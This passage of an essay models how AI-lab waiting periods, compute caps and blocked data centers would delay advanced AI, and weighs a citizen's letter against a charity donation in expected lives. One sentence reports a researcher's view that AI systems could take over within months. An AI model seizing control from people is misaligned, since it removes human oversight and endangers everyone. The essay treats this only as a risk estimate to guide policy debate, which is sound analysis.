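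Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable AI. Though shorter than six weeks, this wait could have a larger effect because it applies to every such model, including later ones that may speed up research much more. Lifland estimates that keeping the rule throughout a period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that the 14-day rule would delay superintelligence by 37 days. This delay is longer because superintelligence comes after full automation, so more of the waits add up before it.

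Larger changes would cause longer delays. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of a company's computing power used to make AI more capable. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would add about a year before an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development.

To compare these measures, suppose that each year of delay cuts the risk of extinction by 2 percentage points. This number is only illustrative, and the delays are to slightly different milestones:

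| Measure | Modeled delay | Cut in risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days | 0.01 |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | 0.08 |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months | 0.3 |
| 15% cap on computing for capabilities | About 1 year | 2 |

The cap would do about 150 times as much good as the pretraining delay, though journalists could call either one a slowdown. A citizen deciding whether to support a "pause" therefore needs to know whether it would stop research or only one stage of training.

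The two-to-three-day figure leaves out the reasons Anthropic gave for the delay. If six weeks of security work prevents a thief from stealing the model, or better alignment prevents a disaster, the benefit doesn't depend on how late dangerous capabilities arrive. The figure also leaves out any pressure on other companies to delay too. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post mentions that Anthropic is also moving researchers from capabilities to safety, which could slow progress further.

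The delay may also have slowed Anthropic less than it seems. Another commenter asks whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

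### Whether fewer data centers would do more

A shortage of data centers would be harder to work around than a delayed training run, because both training and experiments need computing power. Larsen and Dean argue that any real slowdown requires reducing the inputs to AI development, such as computing or labor, or making companies use them less efficiently. Blocking data centers directly reduces the supply of computing.

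The AI Futures model can't show how large the effect would be, because it takes the growth of computing power as given. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the model and assumes that computing power grows to about 2.8 times its previous level each year. At that rate, if a company has 10% less computing power than it planned, its computing power is about 37 days behind schedule. Its AI would probably fall behind by less, since better algorithms also drive progress.

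Local opposition has probably not stopped anything close to 10%. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) cites an estimate from the research firm Gartner that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030. Data Center Watch's first report, in 2025, counted $18 billion of blocked projects, about a quarter of 1% of that spending. If the true total is now ten times as large, and companies can't build elsewhere, computing would be about nine days behind schedule.

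A developer that is short of chips could also keep its research going by serving fewer customers, which would give the public slower chatbots and no extra safety. MacCarthy and Klaus instead expect slower growth to push developers toward useful applications. A law that limited computing for research would do that more reliably.

A large data center usually takes at least a year to build, so a town that blocked one in November 2026 mostly affected the supply of computing from 2028 onward. The AI Futures Project's median forecast is that AI will be able to automate nearly all white-collar work by July 2027. If that is right, most of these votes came too late to affect when such AI arrives. In ronbodkin's version of the model, which assumes AI learns hard-to-measure research skills more slowly, such AI arrives in February 2029, so the votes could still have some effect.

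Investors may slow construction more than voters do. AI stocks crashed in early November, and President Trump blamed the Democratic victory. MacCarthy and Klaus reply that the stocks had been falling before the election because investors doubted that AI would earn enough to justify its cost. If Trump was even partly right, voters may have slowed AI more by frightening investors than by blocking sites.

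### From one letter to expected lives

The whole chain from a citizen's act to the level of risk can now go into one calculation. All of its inputs are illustrative. Suppose an act has a 1 in 10 million chance of changing a policy, the earlier estimate for a letter to a member of the US House. Suppose also that the policy would cut the risk of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and that 8.2 billion people are alive. The expected number of lives saved is

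1/10,000,000 × 0.001 × 8,200,000,000 = 0.82

The estimate of 0.82 lives assumes that the policy helps. If it is 60% likely to help and 40% likely to do equal harm, the expected benefit falls to 0.82 × (0.6 − 0.4), or about 0.16 lives.

The next table starts from 0.16 and changes one input at a time:

| Input | Starting value | Lower value | Lives saved | Higher value | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
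| Chance of changing the policy | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 500 million | 0.003 | 1 in 110,000 | 15 |
| Cut in extinction risk, in points | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Chance that the policy helps | 60% | 40% | −0.16 | 80% | 0.49 |

The chance of changing the policy has the widest range here, from the earlier estimate for holding one more opinion to the estimate for an early letter to a state legislator. A state law would probably cut the risk by less than a federal one, so 15 lives is too optimistic for that letter. Citizens have some control over this chance because they can choose whom to contact and when.

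The chance that a policy helps matters most in deciding whether to support it, because no other input can turn a benefit into a harm. If that chance falls to 50%, supporting the policy is worth nothing, however likely the effort is to succeed. If an evening's reading helps someone choose a better policy and raises the chance from 60% to 70%, every letter they write afterward is worth twice as much.

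Assuming equal harm is probably too pessimistic for a law like SB 53. Publishing a safety framework costs a company some money and might create false confidence, but it seems unlikely to raise extinction risk by as much as a good disclosure could lower it. If the harm were a tenth as large as the benefit, the 0.16 would become 0.46. Equal harm is more plausible for a pause that binds only careful companies. One signer of *Pacing the Frontier*, the AI employees' letter, warns that a badly implemented international slowdown could make things worse.

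Informed people disagree most about the middle row. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, which would make good domestic rules extremely valuable. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement, so domestic rules alone would leave most of the risk in place. Someone who puts the chance of extinction below 0.1% must reject the starting value, because a law can't reduce the risk by more than its total.

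They also disagree about how much time is left. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. An audit requirement that starts in 2028 would be useless if Christiano's timing is right, but could be quite valuable if dangerous AI is ten years away.

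### What else the time could do

Even 0.16 lives is a lot for an hour's work. Charity evaluators such as GiveWell estimate that the most effective health charities save a life for roughly $5,000, so someone who spent that hour earning $30 and donated it would save about 0.006 lives. On the 60% assumption, a letter does more good than the donation if it has at least a 1 in 270 million chance of changing the policy.

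The donation would be better if the law cut the risk by only 0.001 points, because the letter would then need a 1 in 2.7 million chance of success to match it, which is higher than the earlier estimate for a House member. The evidence for the donation is also much stronger, since researchers can count deaths from malaria but have to guess how much an AI law lowers the risk of extinction. A person who distrusts tiny chances of huge benefits has another reason to prefer the donation.

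Most people can't earn an extra $30 whenever they have a free hour, so they often don't have to choose between writing one letter and donating. They could write the letter instead of watching television and still donate. The trade-off is more serious for someone thinking of quitting a job to campaign. Two thousand hours of work at $30 an hour earns $60,000, enough to save about 12 lives if donated. To match that, a year of campaigning would need about a 1 in 140,000 chance of changing the policy if the law cuts the risk by 0.1 points, or about a 1 in 1,400 chance if it cuts the risk by 0.001 points.
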